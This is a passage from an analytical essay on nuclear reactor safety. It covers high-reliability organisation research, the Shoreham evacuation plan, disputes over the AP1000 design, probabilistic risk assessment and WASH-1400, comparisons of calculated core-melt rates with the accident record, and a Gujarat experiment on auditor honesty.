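Perrow thought that only a small minority of accidents were of this kind. Nick Pidgeon, Turner's later co-author, wrote in the 1997 edition of Turner's book that complexity and coupling are hard to apply in practice and may not be independent. A system's unexpected interactions are also much easier to identify after an accident than before, so the theory explains accidents better than it predicts them.

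### Organisations that expect to fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley, joined by the psychologist Karl Weick, answered Perrow by studying dangerous organisations with very few accidents. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a Californian nuclear plant. Perrow had argued that no organisation could cope with both complexity, which requires people on the spot to use their judgement, and tight coupling, which requires central control. The Berkeley group saw carrier crews cope with both. Officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but when aircraft were landing every minute or so, decisions passed to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

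These crews also rewarded people for reporting bad news. In one well-known story, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day they held a ceremony to praise the seaman. According to Weick, safety takes constant small corrections, but outsiders see only that nothing goes wrong, so managers can conclude that nothing needs doing. Weick's explanation of over-confidence is therefore close to Vaughan's, though Weick thought a well-run organisation could resist it.

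Aircraft carriers may be too favourable an example for nuclear power. Their crews land aircraft every day and quickly see the results of a mistake, while a reactor's staff may never see a severe accident outside a simulator. The Berkeley group also chose organisations because they had good records, the reverse of Turner's selection problem. La Porte did not think their success was easy to copy, and titled a 1996 article "High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk".

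Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the public record had suggested, even though the case had seemed to favour the high-reliability school. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident.

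Some of the incidents Scott Sagan studied came from the safeguards themselves. In 1968 the US Air Force kept a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs in the air near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if communications failed, the crew could report whether the base still existed. That January a fire on board brought one of these bombers down a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost their warning station and their back-up check at once, which might have looked like the start of an attack. Sagan also found that military organisations often learned little from such incidents, because people had reasons to hide them or to present them as proof that the safeguards worked.

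Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed good organisations could prevent every accident, only that some did much better than theory predicted. Both sides accept that the close calls happened and that none led to war, but they disagree about whether a close call is evidence of effective safeguards or luck. This is hard to settle without knowing how many close calls went unrecorded.

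### The Shoreham evacuation plan

Organisations also have to make safety claims about events they have almost no experience of. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), called some of these claims fantasy documents, meaning plans for controlling a disaster that nobody knows how to control. Such plans have little practical use, but they help convince regulators, the public and sometimes the planners that someone is in charge.

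Clarke's nuclear case is the Shoreham plant on Long Island, east of New York City. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to have emergency plans covering roughly the surrounding ten miles. In 1983 the county decided that no evacuation of such a crowded, narrow island could work and refused to take part. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and help people leave.

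The Long Island evacuation plan depended on residents outside the danger zone staying at home so that those inside could get out. The accident at Three Mile Island gave reason to doubt that they would. The governor had advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all, but roughly 140,000 left. The company's experts relied instead on evidence from floods, storms and chemical spills, in which people tend to behave sensibly and emergency workers usually turn up. Clarke objected that planners had assumed a radiation accident would be similar. The comparison had some basis, but it was mostly guesswork because nobody had ever evacuated Long Island.

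The NRC granted Shoreham a full licence in 1989. By then its owner had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, and the plant never operated commercially.

It is unclear whether the company believed its plan would work. It needed a plan to get a licence, so it had a strong reason to write one even if it had doubts. Belief could have come later. Drills mostly test whether staff can follow a plan, but after several good drills a new manager might easily conclude that the plan would work.

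### What a very small number claims

Downer extends this kind of doubt to the calculations that make severe accidents look too unlikely to matter. Every test leaves out some features of the real world, and engineers have to judge which ones are safe to omit. In 1988 part of the fuselage of a Boeing 737 tore away over Hawaii because its aluminium had weakened in a way that depended on its rivets, manufacturing flaws and salty air. Nobody had tested that combination, so the design did not allow for it. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that follows from a reasonable but false belief. Unlike Perrow's accidents, an epistemic accident can have a single cause, and engineers can prevent a repeat once they understand it.

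*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) applies this reasoning to reactors, using Westinghouse's AP1000 as its example. The NRC certified the design in 2005 and again, after changes, in 2011. Westinghouse calculated a core-melt frequency of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or about once in 2.4 million years, and a large release about once in 27 million years.

Their argument starts from the lack of service data. A carmaker can count how often its cars break down. If a reactor design runs for *T* reactor-years without a core melt, however, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*T*. Confirming Westinghouse's figure would therefore take about

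$$\frac{3}{4.2 \times 10^{-7}} \approx 7\text{ million reactor-years}$$

Even 400 identical AP1000s would need nearly 18,000 years. Engineers must rely instead on the models used in probabilistic risk assessment.

A very low estimate therefore also requires very high confidence in the models. Downer and Ramana say it would make almost no sense for experts to be 99.9999999 per cent certain that a reactor will not fail but only 80 per cent certain of that number, because the doubt should already be part of the estimate. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the AP1000 models have missed something important, and that the core-melt rate would then be 1 in 10,000. The overall rate becomes:

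$$0.99 \times (4.2 \times 10^{-7}) + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

This rate is more than three times Westinghouse's figure, and most of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. A 10 per cent doubt would raise it to about 25 times Westinghouse's figure. Risk analysts publish uncertainty ranges, but a range is much easier to give for a pump's failure rate than for everything the model leaves out.

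Engineers' ignorance affects the reactor itself as well as the estimate of its risk. If they do not know that a steel wall corrodes in damp air, they will leave corrosion out of the risk calculation and also fail to protect the wall. Weather forecasting is different, because a meteorologist's inability to predict London's weather ten weeks ahead does not make rain more likely. Downer and Ramana conclude that any reason to doubt a reactor's reliability estimate is also a reason to doubt the reactor.

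### The AP1000's open shield building

The AP1000 is supposed to keep itself cool for three days without outside power. Its reactor sits in a steel containment vessel inside a concrete shield building with a large water tank in the roof. In an emergency, valves open and water runs down the outside of the hot vessel. Air enters through openings in the side of the building, absorbs heat and rises out of the top, as in a chimney. The design needs far fewer pumps than older plants such as Fukushima, where flooded generators were a major weakness, but it also gives up decades of experience with pumped cooling.

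Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear executive working for a group that challenged the certification, objected to the openings in the shield building. Unlike an ordinary shield building, one with openings cannot hold back radioactive material that escapes from the containment, and Gundersen argued that the chimney effect would spread the material faster. He also argued that moist air might corrode the steel containment, which would now have to hold the material in on its own. Westinghouse and the NRC answered that regular inspections would find corrosion in time. Gundersen replied that inspections had missed it before, as at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, where corrosion had eaten through the containment's steel before anyone found it in 2009. The NRC's outside advisory committee invited Gundersen to present the case in 2010, but neither Westinghouse nor the NRC was formally required to answer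 it.

The other dispute took place inside the NRC. John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked there since 1974, thought that parts of the shield building were too brittle. Its walls are concrete between steel plates, held together by steel ties. The ties are closely spaced in about 40 per cent of the wall and about three times further apart in the rest, called Module 2. In one test a Module 2 sample broke suddenly instead of bending. Another test ended early because the laboratory's equipment could not apply enough force. Ma (2010) argued in *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package* that Module 2 failed the concrete code that Westinghouse and the NRC had agreed to use. Two outside consultants had also recommended changing the module.

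NRC managers answered that the code was not a legal requirement and had not been written for this kind of wall. Westinghouse had found test data on similar structures, and its computer models showed that the building could withstand roughly three times the design earthquake. In the models, the stronger sections yielded first, which protected Module 2. Ma objected that the software was meant for simpler structures and that Westinghouse had left out the unusual joints between different types of wall because they were hard to model. Ma thought a new type of building called for more caution. The managers conceded that Ma's changes would produce "a more robust structure" but said the rules did not require them. They said that without specific evidence that the results were wrong, they had "no basis for rejecting the applicant's approach".

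This puts the burden of proof on the person who doubts the model, as happened to Thiokol's engineers. Downer and Ramana are right that the NRC ended the dispute through procedure rather than evidence. But they say little about the earlier review, in which the NRC did not simply accept Westinghouse's claims. In October 2009 it told the company that it had not shown that parts of the building could withstand the required loads, as Power Magazine reported. Westinghouse then thickened the steel plates, added ties and redesigned the roof. The agency raised further questions about the building before final certification, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC*.

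### Wrong, or only unknowable?

Downer and Ramana make two claims that need different evidence. One is that nobody can know that a reactor's failure rate is as low as the official figures. The arithmetic supports this well. In 1978 an expert panel that reviewed the NRC's first big risk study also concluded that a complete and precise calculation was "impossibly difficult". The AP1000 disputes also support it, because they show how much depended on judgements about inspectors and software.

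They also claim that reactors are probably less reliable than the figures suggest. Uncertainty alone does not prove this, because an unreliable estimate of the accident rate could be too high, and engineers often make pessimistic assumptions when they are unsure. But when the estimate is this low, a missed hazard could put the true rate much further above it than pessimistic assumptions could put it below. Suppose Westinghouse's models overstated the known risks tenfold. With a 1 per cent chance of a missed hazard, as before, the overall rate would still be more than double the published figure. The estimate is therefore probably too low, though nobody can say by how much. Comparing estimates with actual accidents provides a separate test. Airliners are also complex and have an excellent record, so the complexity of reactors does not prove the claim either. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*,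 attributes the airliners' record to practices that other industries cannot easily copy.

An estimate can also be badly wrong without making the reactor unacceptable. With a 10 per cent chance of a missed hazard, the invented example gives a core-melt rate of about 1 in 100,000, still only a tenth of the NRC's benchmark. If the missed hazard were ten times worse, the plant would narrowly miss the benchmark. The calculation cannot show which assumption is right, so choosing between them requires judgement.

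Whether the NRC believes its own risk calculations is less clear than Downer and Ramana sometimes suggest. They report that its leading risk experts privately regard the calculations as better for comparing designs than for measuring absolute risk. In 1990 the commissioners refused to make such numbers a licensing requirement, which also suggests doubt. But under guidelines from 2004, staff were to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee" when discussing reactor safety with the public, because these might cause outrage. An organisation can be over-confident in its official statements even when many of its experts are not.

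Downer and Ramana also connect over-confidence to capture. They argue that industry influence is especially worrying in nuclear regulation because a regulator's mistakes can stay hidden for decades. The influence they describe is much like Kwak's cultural capture, and works through the interpretation of ambiguous evidence. This is plausible, but the AP1000 case is weak evidence for it. The NRC sided with Westinghouse on Module 2 and on corrosion, after forcing it to redesign much of the building. To show a bias, a study would have to examine many such judgements and find that the NRC decided doubtful ones in the industry's favour more often than the engineering justified.

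## Calculated accident rates against the accident record

The accident record can help settle whether official accident rates are too low. The world's power reactors have run for more than 18,500 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. That is far too few to confirm a rate of one core melt in two million years, but enough to show that a rate is badly wrong, if people can agree on which accidents to count.

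### How the multiplication works

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with an event that disrupts a plant, such as a storm that cuts it off from the electricity grid. An event tree then branches at each safeguard that could prevent damage to the fuel. For example, the diesel generators either start or fail, and the staff either restore power in time or don't. Analysts use a fault tree to estimate the probability at each branch, tracing a failure such as "no power from the generators" back to parts whose failure rates engineers can measure. They approximate the probability of the failure by adding the probabilities of the underlying faults if any one of them would cause it, or multiply those probabilities if all the faults must happen together.

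Suppose a plant loses the grid once in 20 years, each of its two generators fails to start one time in 50, and the staff fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. The rate of core damage by this route is:

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{10} = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is once in 500,000 reactor-years. The analyst does the same for every other sequence that could melt the fuel, and the sum is the core damage frequency.

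Multiplying a few ordinary failure rates together gives a very small one. According to a history that Raju cites, General Electric estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure in 1966 at one in a million a year by assuming that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years. The calculation is correct only if the three fail independently.

Raju uses Fukushima Daiichi to show how wrong that assumption can be. The plant had 13 back-up diesel generators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing exactly 12 of them in the same year would be:

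$$13 \times \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^{12} \times \frac{9}{10} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-11}$$

This is about once in 85 billion years. In March 2011 one tsunami did it.

A competent analyst would allow for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards. PRAs usually do this by assuming that a fixed share of failures affects every copy of a part. If one generator failure in ten also takes out the other generator, the chance of losing both in the invented plant rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 430, and core damage becomes nearly six times as likely. Analysts can estimate that share from ordinary faults such as bad fuel or a repeated maintenance error, but it does not account for a flood they have left out. If a flood that cuts the grid, disables both generators and keeps the staff from restoring power occurs once in 10,000 years, it adds fifty times as much risk as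 the original sequence. The total then depends almost entirely on the flood estimate, however carefully the analysts studied the generators.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, describe a less obvious version of the same problem. Core damage frequency is the rate of events that could damage the core, multiplied by the share of those events that get past the safeguards. PRAs usually take that share to be the fraction of time the safeguards are out of action, which is right only if events are equally likely whether or not the safeguards are working. Suppose the safeguards are down 1 per cent of the time, but events are five times as frequent then because the same maintenance work disables a pump and disturbs the reactor. Nearly 5 per cent of events would then happen while the safeguards were down. Wortman and colleagues conclude that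 calculated frequencies are biased low and that regulators should stop relying on them. The calculated frequency could instead be too high at a plant that postpones maintenance whenever a storm is forecast. They admit that plant records contain too little data to measure how events and safeguard outages are related.

### WASH-1400 and the NRC's change of mind

The first PRA of a nuclear power plant was the AEC study that Commissioner James Ramey had been wary of publishing. The AEC told Congress in August 1972 that it had begun the study to inform its recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits what the industry must pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which is known both as the Rasmussen report and by its document number, WASH-1400. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who discussed the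 plan with Rasmussen, liked it but wondered whether they dared to begin before they knew how to do the work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The full report was nearly a foot thick, so most politicians and journalists relied on the executive summary. The summary put the yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion for a person living near a reactor, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. Charts compared reactors with hurricanes, dam failures and meteors. The charts included only deaths soon after an accident and left out those from later cancers, an omission Rasmussen's team disclosed in a footnote.

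The team also called it "significant" that American reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. Raju points out that this was not significant. Even if fuel had melted once in every 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times as often as the study estimated, there would have been an 82 per cent chance of no melting in 200 reactor-years.

The NRC's chairman praised the final version as "a soundly based and impressive work". Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in July 1977 the NRC set up a review panel under Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its members ranged from a researcher at the utilities' own institute to the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who was more sceptical than the rest. The panel published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory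 Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

The panel discussed a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama seven months before the NRC published the final study. Builders had broken the rules by running cables for supposedly separate safety systems too close together, so one fire disabled several systems. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only pump still adding water was a small one meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. A reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

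Rasmussen's team had added an appendix that put the chance of a core melt, once the fire had started, at 1 in 300. One step concerned the last four valves, which shared a tank of compressed air and stopped working when it ran out after five and a half hours. The team treated the failure as random, with that average time to failure, and so calculated a 63 per cent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car go 250 miles on a full tank and giving it a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

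The panel could not tell whether the study's calculated rate of core melts was too high or too low, but it was certain the stated margins of error were too narrow. The study's poor handling of common-cause failures and its unconvincing dismissal of fires and earthquakes made reactors look too safe. Other errors had the opposite effect, such as giving staff little credit for the kind of improvisation that had saved Browns Ferry.

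Lewis and colleagues also explained why common causes are so dangerous. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with odds of one in a hundred, engineers will see the first two together about a hundred times for every accident, and can learn from them. A fire or flood can cause all three without such warnings. The panel thought the best protection was to deal with these events directly, and listed floods and tsunamis among them.

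In its January 1979 policy statement, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Staff could use the figures to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision. The commissioners still wanted PRA used more, as the panel had recommended. The panel had also complained that the NRC paid too little attention to one of the study's best findings, the importance of small leaks and human error. Two months after the policy statement, operators at Three Mile Island misread a small leak, and fuel melted.

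This is unusually clear evidence of over-confidence, because the NRC put both the praise and the retraction in writing. It is harder to say whether the industry had anything to do with it. Lewis told the commissioners that the executive summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the report. The panel also found that the team had evaded some good objections from reviewers. But most of the work took place at the headquarters of an agency that had promoted reactors for two decades, so the agency did not need a company to ask for a reassuring summary. The NRC corrected itself in just over three years, after pressure from Congress.

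### Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years

Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* compares newer calculations with what has happened since. By the end of 2012 the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima. That is one in about 1,900 reactor-years, or one in about 2,500 if Fukushima counts once. (Raju's list dates Three Mile Island to 1977 instead of 1979, which makes no real difference to the result.)

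The companies hoping to sell reactors to India claimed much lower rates. The figures Raju collected were 1 in 10 million per reactor-year for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, 5.09 in 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 7.08 in 10 million for the EPR, made by the French company Areva. Downer and Ramana give 4.2 in 10 million for the AP1000, a difference too small to matter here.

Even the highest of these rates implies almost no accidents:

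$$(7.08 \times 10^{-7}) \times 15{,}247 \approx 0.011$$

If every reactor had been as safe as Areva's figure, the world should have had about a hundredth of an accident by 2012. It had six or eight. To turn this into a probability, Raju begins by treating all accident rates as equally likely and updates on the record with Bayes' theorem. For a claimed rate $\lambda_0$, $T$ reactor-years and $n$ accidents, the chance that the true rate is no higher than claimed is roughly:

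$$\frac{(\lambda_0 T)^{n+1}}{(n+1)!}$$

The chance that Areva's figure is correct is about 5 in 10²⁴ with eight accidents and about 3 in 10¹⁸ with six. Raju warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, but they remain tiny under any reasonable change to the assumptions.

However, the test concerns past reactors, and Areva's claim was about a new design. Raju tries to meet this objection by letting safety improve exponentially with experience, and still puts the chance that Areva is right below 1 in 10 billion. But the model assumes that reactors have become at most fifty times safer since the early days. A fleet that averaged one accident in 2,500 reactor-years and improved by the full fifty times would now have about one in 30,000. That is still about forty times the rate Areva claimed, so the assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion. It is reasonable to doubt that any company has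 made reactors more than 500 times safer than the historical average, but past accidents cannot prove that none has.

### A fairer comparison

The accident record is a better test of what regulators and operators believed about existing reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) puts typical PRA results for existing plants between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Over 15,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents at these rates is 1.5 and 0.15, respectively. The table gives the chance of at least as many accidents as happened, using four accident counts from the literature and assuming that accidents are independent.

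| Who counts this way | Accidents | Chance if the true rate was 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it was 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 19% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 7% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 0.4% | 1 in 70 million |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 0.02% | 1 in 180 billion |

A rate of 1 in 100,000 is too low to fit any count of accidents, even the industry's own. A rate of 1 in 10,000, the NRC's benchmark, is compatible with the narrowest count but looks doubtful on the wider ones. The official figures for the existing fleet were therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of two to five if they were near 1 in 10,000 and by far more if near 1 in 100,000.

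The count of four comes from *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018), which leaves out experimental and military reactors and treats Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused it. It includes a 1967 accident at Dumfries in Scotland that is missing from Raju's list, and omits Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, so researchers disagree even about which power reactors have melted. Rose and Sweeting's earlier paper, *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), gave the rate as one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. With only four accidents, the 95 per cent interval is wide, running from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, and it includes the NRC's benchmark.

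They also predicted about three more core melts in 25 years if the world kept 443 reactors. By the time the industry had passed 18,500 reactor-years, it had added roughly 3,700 since their data ended. At their rate, one more melt would be expected over that period. None had occurred, but there was a 37 per cent chance of that even if their rate was correct. Adding those years lowers the estimated rate only slightly, to about one melt in 4,600 reactor-years.

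WASH-1400 holds up better against the accident record than its reputation suggests. It covered only American water-cooled reactors, and by the end of 2011 the United States had had one core melt at a commercial power plant in about 3,730 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was 17 per cent. The American record is too short to show that the central figure was wrong, though the Lewis panel's criticism of the margins of error still holds.

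### Adding the smaller accidents

Several groups have tried to escape the shortage of core melts by studying lesser accidents too. Sornette and colleagues used a database of 99 events between 1952 and 2009, compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool from archives and press reports. An event qualified if it killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. They found that the chance of a loss of at least $S$ follows a power law:

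$$\Pr(\text{loss} \geq S) = \frac{C}{S^{0.7}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant. Losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare, even among the largest losses. In the PRA curve used for comparison, which dates from WASH-1400, losses quickly become very rare above $1 billion. The database had roughly a hundred times as many losses above that level as the curve predicted.

Sornette and colleagues suggest that PRA underestimates how easily one failure leads to the next. In their simple model, an accident either stops or gets worse at each of a series of steps. The PRA curve fits a 90 per cent chance of getting worse at each step, whereas the real losses fit 95 per cent. Over fifty steps, that difference makes an accident about fifteen times as likely to get through all fifty.

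The comparison probably exaggerates the gap because the two sources count different losses. Property damage in WASH-1400 covered the costs of moving people out, cleaning up land and keeping contaminated food and water from the public. Sovacool's database also includes wrecked equipment and lost production, which can be very expensive even when no radioactive material escapes, and it covers other nuclear facilities as well as reactors. Sornette and colleagues themselves thought the database too unreliable to base policy on.

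Spencer Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette later built a larger database for *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016). It covers 216 events from 1952 to 2014 across the whole industry, including fuel factories and waste stores. They measured severity in dollars, including a set amount for each death, and concentrated on the 104 events that cost at least $20 million because smaller ones often go unreported. These had become much rarer since the 1970s, especially after Chernobyl, and had levelled off at about three per thousand reactors per year. But nearly one in ten cost more than $1 billion, and Chernobyl and Fukushima accounted for 84 per cent of all the damage.

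With 388 reactors running, Wheatley and colleagues expected a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, or one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. That rate is only about 1.2 to 3 times the 1 in 100,000 that Sornette and colleagues give as the upper end of PRA estimates for large releases, although it sounds alarming as a forecast for the world. The forecast is also fragile. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), an earlier version using 174 events, gave a 50 per cent chance within 50 years.

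Nobody publishes a full list of nuclear accidents. Countries must report events above a certain severity to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it keeps the reports public for only twelve months, according to Rose and Sweeting, so researchers rely on newspapers. Sovacool's data include 54 accidents in the United States, where about 15 would be expected at the rate in other countries. American plants may be less safe, or American reporters and regulators may notice more accidents. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) also had to reconstruct the record for *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*. They put the historical chance of an accident at the top level of the international severity scale, which only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached, at 14 per cent in any five-year period.

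### What defenders of PRA reply

PRA specialists have told Wheatley and colleagues that critics misread the numbers. Many PRAs cover only normal operation, or only failures that start inside the plant, so an accident that begins with a tsunami does not contradict them. This is a good defence of the analysts, but it does little to justify quoting their result as the risk of an accident. Nor does it apply to every PRA. Raju notes that Westinghouse's figure for the AP1000 included floods, earthquakes and high winds, and that the company concluded they added little.

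Another reply is that the industry learns from accidents, so the old record overstates today's risk. After Three Mile Island, for example, utilities built control-room simulators that matched their own plants, and the 1957 Windscale fire in England helped to establish the principle of several barriers against radiation. The statistics are mixed. Rose and Sweeting found no sign of learning in a list of 16 incidents from the *Guardian* newspaper. In Sovacool's data, the accident rate fell from 10 per thousand reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010, while the industry's experience grew 150-fold. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the learning as patchy, especially across borders, but also finds that nuclear power has harmed health and the environment less than most other ways of making electricity, even with Chernobyl and Fukushima included. Reactors could therefore still be safer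 than coal even if the official core-melt rate is seriously wrong and the true rate is several times higher.

Raju insists on counting each of the three Fukushima meltdowns, since each reactor also contributes its own years of operation, and calls it incorrect to count them as one. Separate counting is right for estimating how many cores melt per reactor-year. But the formula for the strength of the evidence assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so the count of six, which treats them as one accident, is safer for that purpose. This shared cause is also a problem for PRA, which has usually treated each reactor as if it stood alone.

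### The chance that the calculation is wrong

New designs are where the record is least useful and the claims are boldest. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg suggested a way to handle such claims in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted partly by assurances that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth. They point out that a calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

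$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The earlier allowance for a missed hazard in the AP1000 was one use of this formula. The accident record offers a less arbitrary value for its second half. Take Areva's figure for the EPR, allow a 5 per cent chance that the calculation is unsound, and assume that in that case the reactor is only as safe as Rose and Sweeting's historical average:

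$$0.95 \times (7.08 \times 10^{-7}) + 0.05 \times (2.7 \times 10^{-4}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-5}$$

The result is about one in 70,000 reactor-years, twenty times Areva's figure, and 95 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. That possibility would add more than the calculated risk itself unless one were over 99.7 per cent sure that the calculation was sound.

The historical average may overstate the risk of a reactor with better safeguards than its predecessors. Assuming the EPR is ten times safer than average even if the calculation is flawed, the estimated risk falls to about 2 in a million, only three times the published figure. Anyone who applies the formula to the published figure must also give the chance that the calculation is wrong and the risk if it is.

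Five per cent is a guess, but a figure near zero would be hard to defend. Raju reports that Boeing estimated the lithium batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight-hours, and it happened twice in the first 52,000. Sornette and colleagues give 2 in a million for the EPR in Finland, so published figures for the EPR differ almost threefold, though differences between sites might explain that.

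Some safety claims were absolute. In January 2011 the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, said that even a core melt with a broken containment could not cause a major radiological disaster at any Western reactor. After Fukushima, Raju recounts, it conceded that this "did not apply to all" Western designs.

Raju also quantifies the argument that suppliers' reluctance to pay for accidents shows they doubt their own figures. Indian law caps accident compensation at about 25 billion rupees. At the Kudankulam rate of 1 in 10 million, covering that sum should cost 2,500 rupees, or about $40, per reactor per year. Foreign suppliers nevertheless said that accepting liability would raise the price of electricity. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the cap, and an insurer would charge more than the expected loss to cover such a rare and enormous accident.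 But if the suppliers had fully believed the 1 in 10 million figure, they would have expected to pay only about $4,000 per reactor per year even with a hundredfold mark-up.

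## Experiments on conflicts of interest, near misses and expert judgement

Suppliers' reluctance to pay for reactor accidents suggests that some of them doubted their own figures, but outsiders can rarely tell what a company's managers believe. Experimenters can learn more by checking the facts themselves and comparing them with an inspector's report, or by paying people to say what they really think. They have studied pollution auditors, accountants, students and NASA staff, among others, so applying the results to a nuclear regulator takes some care.

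### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on inspectors with conflicts of interest took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who measures its emissions in each of three seasons and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

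Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
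- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the worst quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and checked |
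|---|---|---|
| Plants in the experiment | 240 | 233 |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73 per cent of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues considered whether a captured regulator had set the limit where plants could just meet it, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were over the limit, which rules this out.

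In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often under the new one. The result was therefore not due to honest auditors being drawn to the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about six months after the last audit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to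 0.11, which is barely statistically significant. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that pollution fell.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few to give useful estimates. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could pick a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee. The only evidence on a single change comes from the accuracy bonus, which began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, but something else could have changed between the two years.

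The Gujarat auditors were mostly deceiving others, not themselves, because somebody who writes down a reading without taking a sample cannot sincerely believe it. A nuclear engineer who reviews a cooling calculation may have no measurement to check it against, and so could sincerely believe a wrong result.

### Accountants who believed their own bias

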